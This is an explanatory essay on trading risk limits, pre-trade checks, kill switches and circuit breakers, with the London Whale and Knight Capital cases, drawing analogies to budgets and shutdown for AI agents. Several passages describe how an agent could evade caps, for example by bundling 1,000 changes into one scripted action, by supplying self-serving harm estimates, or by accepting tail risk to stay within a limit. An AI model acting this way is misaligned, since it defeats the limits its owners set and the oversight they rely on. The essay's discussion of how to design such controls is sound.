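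Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, prove that in many standard market models, neither a value-at-risk (VaR) limit nor an expected shortfall limit reduces what a trader can achieve if she doesn't care how large a disaster is. They point out that this indifference can be rational, because a trader who bankrupts her employer loses her job and perhaps her reputation, but loses no more if the bankruptcy is ten times as large.

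The proof uses a bet that almost always yields a gain but has a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Suppose a trader sells $1 billion of protection against an event with a chance of one in 100,000, and the buyer pays her $1 million. The event makes up a thousandth of the worst 1 percent of outcomes, so the average payout in that 1 percent is $1 million. The fee exactly offsets this payout, so the trade's expected shortfall is zero.

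*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) treats coherence, which Artzner and colleagues considered desirable, as the weakness of expected shortfall. One of the four properties of a coherent measure is that doubling a position doubles its measured risk, so a position with zero measured risk still has zero when it is doubled. The trader can therefore sell $10 billion of protection, or $100 billion, without coming any closer to her limit.

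This depends on a buyer who will pay a hundred times the expected payout for protection and who believes the trader's bank could pay. Such buyers may not exist for very remote events, but the theory still suggests two improvements. Armstrong and Brigo show that a limit can work if the risk manager's formula gives large losses more than proportional weight, so that a $10 billion loss counts as more than ten times as bad as a $1 billion loss. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) finds that VaR and expected shortfall limits become effective again if the bank applies them throughout the trading period instead of once at the start. As a disaster becomes more likely, it makes up more of the worst 1 percent of outcomes, so the measured risk rises while the trader may still have time to get out.

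### Stress loss

A stress-loss limit doesn't use probabilities. The bank lists bad scenarios, calculates what the portfolio would lose in each, and limits the largest loss. If ten-year yields rise by 50 basis points, the trader loses 50 × $80,000, or $4 million. If two-year yields fall by 50 basis points at the same time, she loses another 50 × $76,000, or $3.8 million, for a total of $7.8 million. The bank needs to know the positions and how they respond to large moves, but it doesn't need to estimate a correlation. Artzner and colleagues showed that scenarios are a general way to build coherent risk measures.

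The stress loss is about 16 times the larger VaR figure, partly because the VaR covers only one day and so gives little warning of a loss that builds up over months. With a correlation of 0.9, it is practically impossible for the two yields to move apart by 100 basis points overnight. But if the daily moves are independent, there is a nearly 1 percent chance that the yields will have moved that far apart, against the trader, at the end of a year.

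A stress test can't measure losses in scenarios that nobody thought to include. If the bank tested only equal moves of 50 basis points in all yields, the trader's stress loss would be $200,000. A trader who knows the scenarios can also design a portfolio around them. She could add five-year bonds and adjust her other positions so that she would lose very little in those scenarios, but she would then lose heavily if only five-year yields moved. The bank can also switch to milder scenarios, as Credit Suisse did for Archegos.

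### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office used all these kinds of measure except a firm limit on notional, and still lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The office invested the bank's surplus deposits, then about $350 billion. Some of its London traders also ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs what happened. The title refers to Bruno Iksil, who placed the trades and whom other traders called the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

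The bank described the portfolio as a hedge that would pay out in a credit crisis. At the end of 2011, it told the office to reduce the portfolio's risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital regulators require. Selling the existing positions would have been expensive, so the traders instead bought contracts that would gain if companies became safer, to offset those that would gain if companies became riskier. They mostly bet on companies with good credit ratings and against companies with poor ones. Like the bond trader, they depended on two sides of a portfolio moving together, and they kept increasing both.

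The measures disagreed sharply about what this did to the risk.

| Measure | What happened in early 2012 |
|---|---|
| Notional | Rose from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months |
| Sensitivity to credit spreads | Exceeded its limit by more than 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April |
| VaR of the whole office | Fell from $132 million to $66 million when the bank changed the model |
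| Comprehensive Risk Measure, an estimate of possible losses over a year | Reached $6.3 billion in late February |

In mid-January, the office's trading pushed the entire bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary limit of $140 million. The office had already been developing a new VaR model, and the bank approved it at the end of the month. The new model cut the office's VaR in half. This ended the breach without the traders selling anything and gave them room to buy more.

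The new model ran on spreadsheets, and an employee had to copy data into them by hand. JPMorgan's own investigation found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. This halved every calculated change, which probably lowered the VaR. In May the bank went back to the old model. It had told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million, and it corrected the figure to $129 million.

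The other measures gave better warnings, but the bank found reasons to discount them. Staff regarded the sensitivity measure as outdated and planned to replace it. When the Comprehensive Risk Measure reached $6.3 billion, the office's chief risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". That estimate was very close to the final loss, though partly by luck. From January to April, the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times, and the bank usually ignored the breach or raised the limit.

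Some of the warning levels depended on reported losses, which the traders also influenced. These contracts had a range of market prices, and the office normally valued its positions near the middle. As losses grew, the traders began to choose prices at the favorable end. By March 16 they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, and using the middle prices would have added $432 million.

Ina Drew, the head of the office, ordered the traders to stop on March 23, but by then the portfolio was too large to sell quickly. On April 10, the office first reported a loss of $6 million for the day. An hour and a half later, it changed the figure to about $400 million, roughly six times the average VaR it had reported for the first quarter. The bank's VaR estimated the loss it would exceed on one day in twenty, so a larger loss was possible, but one this much larger suggested the estimate was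 badly wrong. In September 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million in penalties to American and British regulators.

With a better VaR model, the portfolio would have stayed over its limit in January, but the bank might have raised the limit again. A firm limit on notional, the crudest measure, might have been the most useful. JPMorgan's investigation found that the portfolio had no limits of its own on size. Under a notional limit, the traders could not have tripled the portfolio by arguing that one half offset the other, and they would have had no model to replace.

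### Units for an AI agent

Tokens, dollars, compute and number of actions are like notional value in trading. An AI agent's owner can count them without predicting anything, but the count is a poor guide to harm. An agent might use 100,000 tokens to summarize a long report and only a few dozen to delete a customer database.

A cap on one of these quantities also encourages the agent to use more of another. If it can take only 50 actions, it may write a script that makes 1,000 changes and run it as a single action. Capping several quantities at once, as Ye and Tan do, makes such substitution harder, but a script can still do a lot of damage while staying within every limit.

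A limit on tokens or actions can even discourage caution. An agent that backs up a database before changing it uses more of both than an agent that doesn't, just as a dealer who hedges has a larger gross notional. A limit on expected harm would count the backup in the agent's favor. The owner might require, for example, that the chance of causing more than $10,000 of damage in a day stay below 1 percent.

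To enforce that limit, the owner needs a model of what each action could lead to and how likely that is. Bond traders can build theirs from decades of daily prices, but the owner of an AI agent may have only a few months of logs, perhaps from an earlier version that behaved differently. If the agent supplies the estimates, it is in the same position as the London traders who chose their own prices. An agent that tries to accomplish as much as possible within the limit also has the same incentive as Basak and Shapiro's investor, which is to avoid the moderate harms that count toward the limit and accept a small chance of a very large one.

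The choice of measure matters more when a company runs many copies of an agent. Suppose it runs 100 copies, and each has a 0.5 percent chance per day of a failure that costs $10,000.

| | Copies fail independently | All copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily loss | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 99% one-day VaR | $30,000 | $0 |
| 99% expected shortfall | About $32,000 | $500,000 |
| Largest possible loss | $1 million | $1 million |

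If all the copies share a flaw, the company has a 0.5 percent chance of losing $1 million in a day, but its value at risk is zero because that chance is below 1 percent. Average harm doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the copies fail independently. Expected shortfall does, but only if the company knows that the copies are likely to fail together.

The owner needs to know less to set a stress-loss limit. They list what the agent could do with its current access and add up the cost. If it can spend $50,000 and delete a database that would cost $200,000 to rebuild, its stress loss is $250,000, however well it has behaved so far. The owner can reduce this by keeping a backup that the agent can't reach. Some designs address the same problem by deducting more from the agent's budget for irreversible actions. A harm that isn't on the list, such as the agent sending the database to a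 stranger, would still count as zero.

An owner could combine a fixed cap on spending and actions with an estimate of harm, as long as the estimate can only tighten the cap. If a low estimate could loosen it, anyone who wanted the agent to do more would have reason to look for a model that produced lower estimates.

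## Where is a limit enforced, and what does a kill switch do?

An order to buy shares must usually pass several automatic tests, called pre-trade checks, before it reaches the market. Different companies run these checks because each has its own money at stake and sees a different part of the trader's activity.

### From the trading program to the exchange

Suppose a trading firm's program creates an order to buy 200 shares of a company at $50 each. The order passes through four systems.

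1. The program may contain its own limits, such as the most it can buy in an hour. These are little help if the program itself is faulty.
2. The firm's gateway, a separate system through which all its programs send orders, checks the order against the firm's limits. It can keep track of the firm's positions with every broker.
3. The broker's gateway checks the order again, partly to enforce the firm's credit limit. The broker doesn't see what the firm does through other brokers.
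4. The exchange checks the order before matching it with a seller. It sees the orders of all its members, but not what they do on other exchanges.

The checks at these points overlap. A firm might use these settings, which are invented.

| Check | Setting | An order that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 5% of the last price | A bid of $55 when the last trade was at $50 |
| Maximum size | 500 shares | 2,000 shares, because someone typed an extra zero |
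| Maximum value | $100,000 | 400 shares of a company that trades at $300 |
| Duplicate detection | Three identical orders a second | A fourth identical order from a program stuck in a loop |
| Message rate | 100 messages a second | The 101st message in one second |
| Position | 1,000 shares | An order that could raise the holding to 1,100 shares |
| Credit | $50 million | An order that could raise the debt to $51 million |

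The first five checks catch mistakes, and the gateway can run them without data on what the firm owns. The position and credit checks need an up-to-date record of the firm's holdings, debts and open orders.

A program can get around a limit on order size by dividing a large order into small ones, which trading programs do routinely to avoid moving the price. Suppose a program buys in 50 slices, and each slice pushes the price up by 1 percent. Every slice passes a price collar set at 5 percent from the last price, but by the end the price has risen 64 percent. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) recommends comparing each slice's price with the price when the first slice was sent. With that benchmark, a 5 percent collar would stop the sixth slice.

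An AI agent's spending cap can also be enforced in several places. A limit in the agent's own code resembles the limits inside the trading program. The service that holds the payment credentials is the equivalent of the broker's gateway, because the agent can't spend without it.

### Why open orders count

Suppose the firm may hold at most 1,000 shares of the company. It holds 600 and has open (unfilled) orders to buy another 300. The program now sends an order to buy 200. If the exchange filled every order, the firm would hold 1,100 shares, so the gateway has to refuse the new order, although it could accept one for 100. A check that counted only the shares already held would allow the order for 200, since 600 + 200 is 800.

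Let *H* be the holding, *B* the open orders to buy, *q* the new order and *L* the limit. The check is *H* + *B* + *q* ≤ *L*. Each open order reserves part of the limit until the exchange fills or cancels it.

| Event | Holding | Open buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| The gateway refuses an order for 200 | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| The gateway accepts an order for 100 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
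| The exchange fills 250 | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| The exchange confirms that it has canceled 50 | 850 | 100 | 950 |

The limit applies to the total of open and filled orders. When the exchange fills an order, the shares move from the open count to the filled count and the total stays the same, so a fill can't break the limit. The rule is simple enough that engineers can try to prove that a gateway always follows it.

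This can still go wrong in several ways. For example, the gateway might release the reservation when the program asks to cancel an order instead of when the exchange confirms the cancellation. The order can trade in between, when the program may already have used the released room for something else.

The gateway has to count only purchase orders toward the largest possible long position, and only sale orders toward the largest possible short position. If the firm had open orders to sell 300 shares and the gateway subtracted them, the order for 200 would bring the calculated total to only 800. But the exchange might fill the purchases and not the sales, and the firm would again hold 1,100 shares.

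Timing can cause the same problem. If two programs each send an order for 100 shares when the total is 900, and the gateway checks both orders before it records either, it will accept both. The gateway has to check each order and reserve capacity for it under the limit in a single step.

Reserving the full amount of every order can be too strict for some firms. A firm that offers to buy 300 shares on each of five exchanges may expect only one or two of the offers to trade, but all 1,500 shares count against its limit. It has to make smaller offers or set a higher limit.

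An AI agent's requests raise a further difficulty because the cost of a request may be unknown until it is finished. If a call to a language model could cost up to $2, the payment software can reserve $2, then release $1.70 if the call costs only 30 cents. This works only if the call has a maximum price.

### The American and European rules

Some American brokers used to let customers send unchecked orders to an exchange under the broker's name, an arrangement called naked access. This saved a little time, which matters to firms that compete on speed, but a customer's faulty program could bankrupt the broker. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) ended the practice by introducing Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system must maintain documented controls on the orders they send,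 including those from customers. The controls must enforce credit and capital thresholds and reject orders that exceed reasonable limits on price or size or that look like duplicates. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, over its losses in 2012.

The rule puts these controls under the broker's direct and exclusive control. A customer in a hurry would have a reason to loosen them, and the broker would bear the loss. The broker can use a vendor's software. The National Law Review summarizes a narrow exception that SEC staff explained in 2014. A broker may assign specific regulatory checks to a customer by contract only if the customer is also a broker, is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account.

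The European Union has more detailed rules. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires trading firms that use algorithms to have price collars and limits on the value, size and number of their orders and messages. Firms must count every order toward these limits as soon as they send it. Britain kept a version of the regulation after it left the EU.

RTS 6 also requires a throttle on repetition. After a program has repeated its strategy a set number of times, the system disables it until a designated employee turns it back on. A similar throttle might have stopped the two AI agents in Ye and Tan's example, who spent eleven days asking each other for clarification.

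Under RTS 6, a firm can send an order that its checks have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department has to verify the request, and a designated person has to authorize it. Credit Suisse had far more freedom over its limit for Archegos, and raised it while Archegos was already in breach.

If the firm reaches the exchange through a broker, RTS 6 requires the broker to run checks separate from the firm's. The broker may use tools from a third party or the exchange, but only the broker can set or change the limits. A company that lets its cloud provider enforce an AI agent's budget could use the same arrangement. The provider would run the check, the company would set the limit, and the agent could change neither.

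Before a firm first uses an algorithm, it must also limit the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the size of its positions, and the number of exchanges it uses. Each year, the firm must test whether its systems and controls can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. It must also monitor its trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of an event. A program that sends 100 orders a second can send 500 before an alert arrives, so alerts can't replace checks that block orders.

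Neither set of rules gives a number for any of these limits. Each firm has to choose its own settings and justify them.

### What supervisors have found

In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA, which supervises British financial markets, examined ten firms that trade with their own money. It concluded that all ten had adequate pre-trade checks. At many, an order that failed a check couldn't leave the firm's gateway. But some firms hadn't clearly recorded who was responsible for the checks, and some compliance staff didn't understand the checks well.

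This is a favorable result from a small sample. The FCA started from each firm's assessment of itself, then asked for more data and met firms about specific concerns. It didn't publish any findings about kill switches. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, that it had used attestations (formal confirmations of progress) with two of the firms.

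ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, and its national counterparts investigated pre-trade checks in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash (a sudden drop in prices) in the Nordic countries. Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025) reproduces the finding that most firms had the checks, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

In response, ESMA (2026) published a nonbinding briefing for national supervisors. According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA considers hard limits mandatory and strongly recommends adding soft limits. It also wants firms to count how often each check blocks an order and use the counts to judge whether the check is set correctly. A check that never blocks anything may be too loose, while traders may learn to work around one that blocks orders constantly.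 Firms that trade with AI should cover its use in their annual self-assessments. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* adds that ESMA expects cumulative checks, so that a firm can't avoid a limit by splitting its orders into smaller ones.

The American findings concern how firms use the checks from day to day. FINRA found several kinds of failure.

- Some brokers set limits that were unreasonable for their business, or couldn't show why they had chosen them.
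- Some raised a customer's credit limit during the day and had no procedure to make sure it returned to its former level.
- Some exempted certain types of order from their price checks, including some aggressively priced ones.
- Some relied on several separate systems and never looked at a customer's activity across all of them.
- Some let an exchange set the limits on their orders without being involved, although the law gives the broker exclusive control.

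FINRA doesn't say how common these failures are, but each could let through an order that the broker meant to stop, even with some check in place. FINRA's recommendations include software that automatically returns a temporary limit to its old level, and regular tests of whether hard limits block orders. Both would be easy to apply to an AI agent's budget. If an owner raises an agent's daily cap from $500 to $5,000 for one large purchase, the software can restore the old cap at midnight even if the owner forgets.

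### Pressing the kill switch

Pre-trade checks test each order separately, so a faulty program can lose a lot of money on orders that all pass. A kill switch stops everything the program is doing, usually in six steps.

1. Someone presses the switch, or a threshold such as a $1 million loss triggers it.
2. The firm's gateway stops accepting orders from the program. This has to come first, or the program may replace each canceled order with a new one.
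3. The gateway asks every exchange to cancel the program's open orders.
4. The exchanges confirm the cancellations. Some orders trade before the request arrives, and the firm has to honor those trades.
5. Staff compare the firm's records with those of the exchanges to find out what it now holds.
6. Someone decides what to do with the holdings, and later whether to restart the program.

The firm needs to be sure that its own limits don't slow down the kill switch when it cancels orders. RTS 6 counts cancellations toward the limit on messages, so a program that has just flooded the market with orders may have used up the allowance needed to cancel them.

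RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. They must know which algorithm, trader or customer is responsible for each order, so that they can stop one program without stopping the others. When a firm asked whether this meant building one button that cancels everything, ESMA answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may combine switches and procedures to suit its systems, as long as a single decision is enough to withdraw all orders or any subset. The American rule doesn't mention kill switches by name.

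Several people may be able to stop the same program. Inside the firm, compliance staff need either direct access to the kill switch or constant contact with those who have it. The broker must be able to stop a customer's orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* also requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member sends per second. According to the text on Better Regulation, an exchange can suspend a member on its own initiative or at the request of the member, the regulator, or the clearing firm that guarantees the member's trades. The exchange also needs its own kill switch. The firm therefore can't keep a faulty program running just because it thinks the program is working properly.

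### What the switch leaves behind

Canceling open orders doesn't undo completed trades. Suppose a program is buying $10 million of shares and selling $10 million of stock index futures as a hedge against a fall in the whole market. Someone presses the kill switch after the program has bought all the shares but sold only $4 million of futures. If the shares and the index then both fall by 5 percent, the firm loses $500,000 on the shares and gains only $200,000 on the futures. The full hedge would have gained $500,000 and offset the loss.

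The firm could complete the hedge by selling another $6 million of futures, but not if the kill switch has blocked all its orders. The firm needs a separate way to place orders that reduce its risk, and someone who knows which orders those are. RTS 6 requires firms to plan alternative arrangements for managing the orders and positions that remain after a shutdown.

Shutting down a trading program may also affect the market. Many of these programs are market makers, which continually offer to buy and sell. When one withdraws its offers, other traders get worse prices. If the firm then has to sell the program's holdings, it may get worse prices too. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions. The sensible compromise is usually to cancel the orders at once and sell the holdings gradually.

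Turning off an AI agent can leave a similar mess. Suppose an agent is moving a company's files to a cheaper cloud provider. It has rented the new servers, copied half the files and told the old provider to end the contract on Friday. If the owner turns the agent off, the company pays for both sets of servers, and on Friday it may lose the files that the agent hasn't copied. The owner needs a way to finish or reverse the job without the agent, and a record of every commitment the agent has made.

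### Circuit breakers for the whole market

A kill switch stops one participant because that participant seems to be malfunctioning. A market-wide circuit breaker stops everyone because prices have moved too far, whatever the cause. In the United States, if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all stock trading stops for 15 minutes. Another 15-minute halt follows at 13 percent, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. (The first two halts don't apply late in the afternoon.)

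Halts may make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before trading stops. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how this happens. Some investors are more optimistic than others and borrow money to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can avoid ruin by selling as prices fall. They couldn't sell during a halt, so they have to repay their loans before it begins. As the price nears the threshold, they sell to the pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price, and this pushes the market toward the halt.

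Economists call this the magnet effect. In the model, prices also become much more volatile near the threshold, and there is supporting evidence in market data. A halt in the model hurts investors who trade to share risk, but it can help if most trading is speculation based on mistaken beliefs.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like a magnet effect. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent. The index hit both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day under the rule, and again on January 7. On the morning of January 7, trading resumed for only a minute or two after the 15-minute halt before the market closed for the day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and acknowledged that it had a magnet effect.

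But investors in China had other reasons to sell. The currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. After the rule was gone, the index fell about 5 percent on January 11 and 6 percent on January 26. The market didn't close 7 percent down on either day, which suggests that the rule had made the earlier falls worse, but two days are too few to prove it.

China's thresholds were also unusually close together. After the first halt, a trader knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would keep her from selling until the next day. In the United States, the first two thresholds are 6 percentage points apart, and the second leads only to another short halt. The American market hit the 7 percent threshold on four days in March 2020 and didn't reach 13 percent on any of them.

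The case for halts is that they give buyers time to decide whether the lower prices are a bargain, traders time to find cash for margin calls, and firms time to check whether a program is malfunctioning. The best example is from May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the main stock index future for five seconds. The SEC and CFTC's joint report on the crash found that prices stabilized when trading resumed, and then began to recover. Traders had little time to rush to trade before the pause, and little reason to, because it was so short.

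### A switch for AI trading

In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asked whether AI trading needs market-wide controls of this kind. Sarah Breeden is the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, and she gave the speech at a European Central Bank conference in June. She thought firms were still using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She was concerned that AI agents might respond to the same events in the same way and amplify a fall in prices.

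The Bank is experimenting with simulations to learn which features of AI agents make them act as a herd. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She didn't call for such a switch.

A kill switch for AI trading would be harder to build than either of the controls it resembles. A firm's kill switch requires knowing which program sent each order. A switch for AI trading would also require knowing which programs at different firms use the same AI model, and exchanges don't generally have that information. A switch that stopped all trading wouldn't need it, but would also stop people and programs willing to buy. If AI agents could predict when the switch would operate, they might sell ahead of it, as investors do in Chen and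 colleagues' model.

Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". In automated trading, software already checks every order, while people set the limits, authorize the rare order a firm wants to send despite a block, and decide whether to restart a program that has been shut off. The owner of an AI agent that makes thousands of small purchases could divide the work the same way.

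## What went wrong at Knight Capital?

On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital bought and sold billions of dollars of shares by mistake. The firm took 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. Knight had set a position limit that the software would have reached almost at once, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders.

The most detailed public account is the SEC's order settling its case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. At the time, Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up about 10 percent of all trading in American listed shares.

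### An old program and a reused flag

Many of Knight's orders reached the market through an automated router called SMARS. Another Knight system would give the router a "parent" order, such as an order to buy 1,000 shares, and the router would send smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought them all.

The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new program for small investors' orders on August 1. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and the way Knight made the change caused the accident.

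1. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where an order could still activate it.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS, to use it in another application. This disabled it for Power Peg, but nobody retested Power Peg, so nobody noticed.
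3. In 2012 Knight reused an old flag, a setting attached to each order. Setting the flag to "yes" had once activated Power Peg, and now it was supposed to activate the new code. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.
4. From July 27, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

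Power Peg was harmless as long as no order activated it, so reusing its flag was safe only if the program had been removed from every server. It was still on the eighth server, where orders carrying the flag would now activate it, and it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

Later accounts sometimes add details to the SEC's findings. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), which uses Knight to argue for mathematical proofs of software, reports that a deployment script failed silently, but the SEC found only that a technician had not copied the code.

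### The 45 minutes

At 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight began e-mailing staff about an error in SMARS, described as "Power Peg disabled". Orders for pre-market trading triggered the e-mails, and staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed such messages as alerts, and the recipients generally didn't read them as they arrived.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg and kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent orders. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to SMARS. Several stocks traded more than 100 times a second, according to *Nanex* (2012), a blog post quoting the market-data firm Nanex.

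Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which put Power Peg back on them. Customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so these orders now activated Power Peg on all eight servers instead of one.

The software engineer John Allspaw pointed out in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that going back to the last working version is an ordinary response to trouble after an update. That is usually sensible, but it failed here because Knight had changed the meaning of the flag, and removing the new code didn't change it back.

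| Result | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customer orders that activated Power Peg | 212 |
| Trades | Over 4 million |
| Shares traded | Over 397 million |
| Long positions at the end | About $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Short positions at the end | About $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |
| Loss | Over $460 million |

On average, each customer order led to about 19,000 trades. Knight's own orders moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved more than 10 percent. Knight bought at inflated prices and sold at depressed ones, and then had to reverse those trades.

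Knight's trading also affected other investors. *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam, 2015) found that stocks rose by about 4 percent where the firm built up large long positions and fell by about as much where it built up large short positions. Prices took a day to return to normal, and institutional investors faced higher trading costs for more than a week. The exchange canceled trades in only six stocks, according to The Trade.

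Knight put the loss at about $440 million in a statement the next day, quoted in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). The loss exceeded its second-quarter revenue, which The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) gave as $289 million. A group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million. Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reported that volume on Knight Match, a trading system popular with high-frequency traders, fell 44 percent in August. Knight's parent company combined with a competitor, GETCO, the following July.

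### Why none of the controls stopped the orders

Knight checked orders for errors in three systems before they reached the router. The 212 customer orders passed these checks because they contained no errors. The errors arose inside the router, and Knight had no adequate check between the router and the market.

The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. For a customer order of 1,000 shares, that check could have blocked any child order that would bring the total of traded and open shares above 1,000. Power Peg's counter had once done much the same job, but it was part of the software it was meant to stop. A separate check would have kept working after Knight moved the counter.

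The router had a price collar, which kept an order's limit price within 9.5 percent of the best available price. But the collar would not stop an unwanted order at a normal price, and it didn't apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the open and meant to send them to the opening auction.

The unwanted trades ended up in an internal account called the 33 Account. It temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's software couldn't match to the unfilled part of a parent order. Knight had given the account a gross position limit of $2 million. By the time the orders stopped, Knight's unwanted positions were more than 3,000 times that amount.

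The limit wasn't linked to any automatic control on the firm's total exposure. Any position limits on Knight's trading groups left out open orders. Because the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell which system had created the new ones.

Senior staff saw positions building up in the account at the open. They were watching PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring risk, but it had several weaknesses.

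- It tracked trades only after they had happened, and couldn't block new orders.
- It didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them.
- It didn't send automatic alerts about the firm's exposure.
- It lagged when trading was heavy, and so gave inaccurate figures on August 1.

A dashboard that shows an AI agent's spending but can't block a payment has the first of these weaknesses, even if its figures are accurate.

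Knight also gave staff no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. One trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded limits on profit and loss, but Knight had nothing similar for the router.

Deciding to disconnect is hard without a procedure. Allspaw (2019) compared Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted its own trading for several hours in July 2015 after finding a fault. He and three colleagues praised this as a "sacrifice decision", in which managers accept a sure loss to avoid a possibly larger one. But a newspaper column called the exchange "bumbling" and the halt unnecessary. Managers who expect criticism whether they stop or continue have a reason to wait for more information, and each minute of waiting cost Knight about $10 million on average. With an automatic limit, a firm makes this decision in advance, when nobody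 is under pressure.

### What an enforced limit would have done

Knight's long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average increase of about $2.5 million a second. If the positions grew steadily and all of them counted toward the 33 Account's $2 million limit, Knight reached that limit in less than one second.

Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its final positions. Applying that percentage to smaller positions gives a rough idea of how much less it would have lost by stopping sooner.

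| Time from the open until the orders stop | Positions | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
| 10 seconds | $25 million | $1.7 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The losses in the upper rows are probably too high, because smaller positions would have moved prices less.

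The positions almost certainly didn't grow at a steady rate, since the repair added seven faulty servers partway through. Suppose the eighth server ran alone for 30 minutes, and then all eight ran for the last 15, each at the same speed. The eighth server would have added about $740,000 a second at the start and reached the $2 million limit in just under three seconds. Even if the positions had started growing at a hundredth of the average rate, they would have reached the limit within a minute and a half.

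A check based on PMON's figures would have been much less effective, because PMON lagged. At the average rate, figures one minute old would have let through another $148 million. The check would have had to run on each order before it went out, and count open orders as well as completed trades.

Knight might have set the limit higher than $2 million if it had blocked orders. The 33 Account held positions from several sources, so a brief delay in matching ordinary trades could have stopped a router that handled at least 1 percent of all trading in American listed shares. But a much higher limit would still have saved the firm. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have reached a $100 million limit in about 41 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million.

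On his blog, Kitchen Soap, Allspaw objected that saying what a firm should have done doesn't explain why its staff acted as they did. He wanted to know, for example, what had made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code. The SEC's order doesn't explain this, because the SEC wrote it to establish whether Knight had followed the rules. Allspaw also argued that people judge controls by their outcomes. Knight's controls were the same the day before the accident, when few would have called them inadequate.

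A reader who signed as JC replied that asking for limits at the gateway wasn't hindsight, because the market access rule had required them since before the accident. Allspaw answered that the rule left each firm to decide which thresholds were "appropriate". That is a fair point about how high to set a limit, but Knight had already set one, and its software didn't apply it to orders. Almost any limit would have helped if the software had enforced it.

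### What a limit would not have fixed

An enforced limit would have capped the loss but not prevented the fault. The eighth server would still have had the wrong code, and the limit would have stopped SMARS soon after the open on the first day of the new program. Customers' orders would have waited or gone elsewhere, and Knight would have had to sell about $2 million of unwanted positions. If staff had restarted SMARS without finding the cause, the fault would have recurred. The limit would therefore have had to carry over between restarts, because a new $2 million allowance each time could have added up to a large loss.

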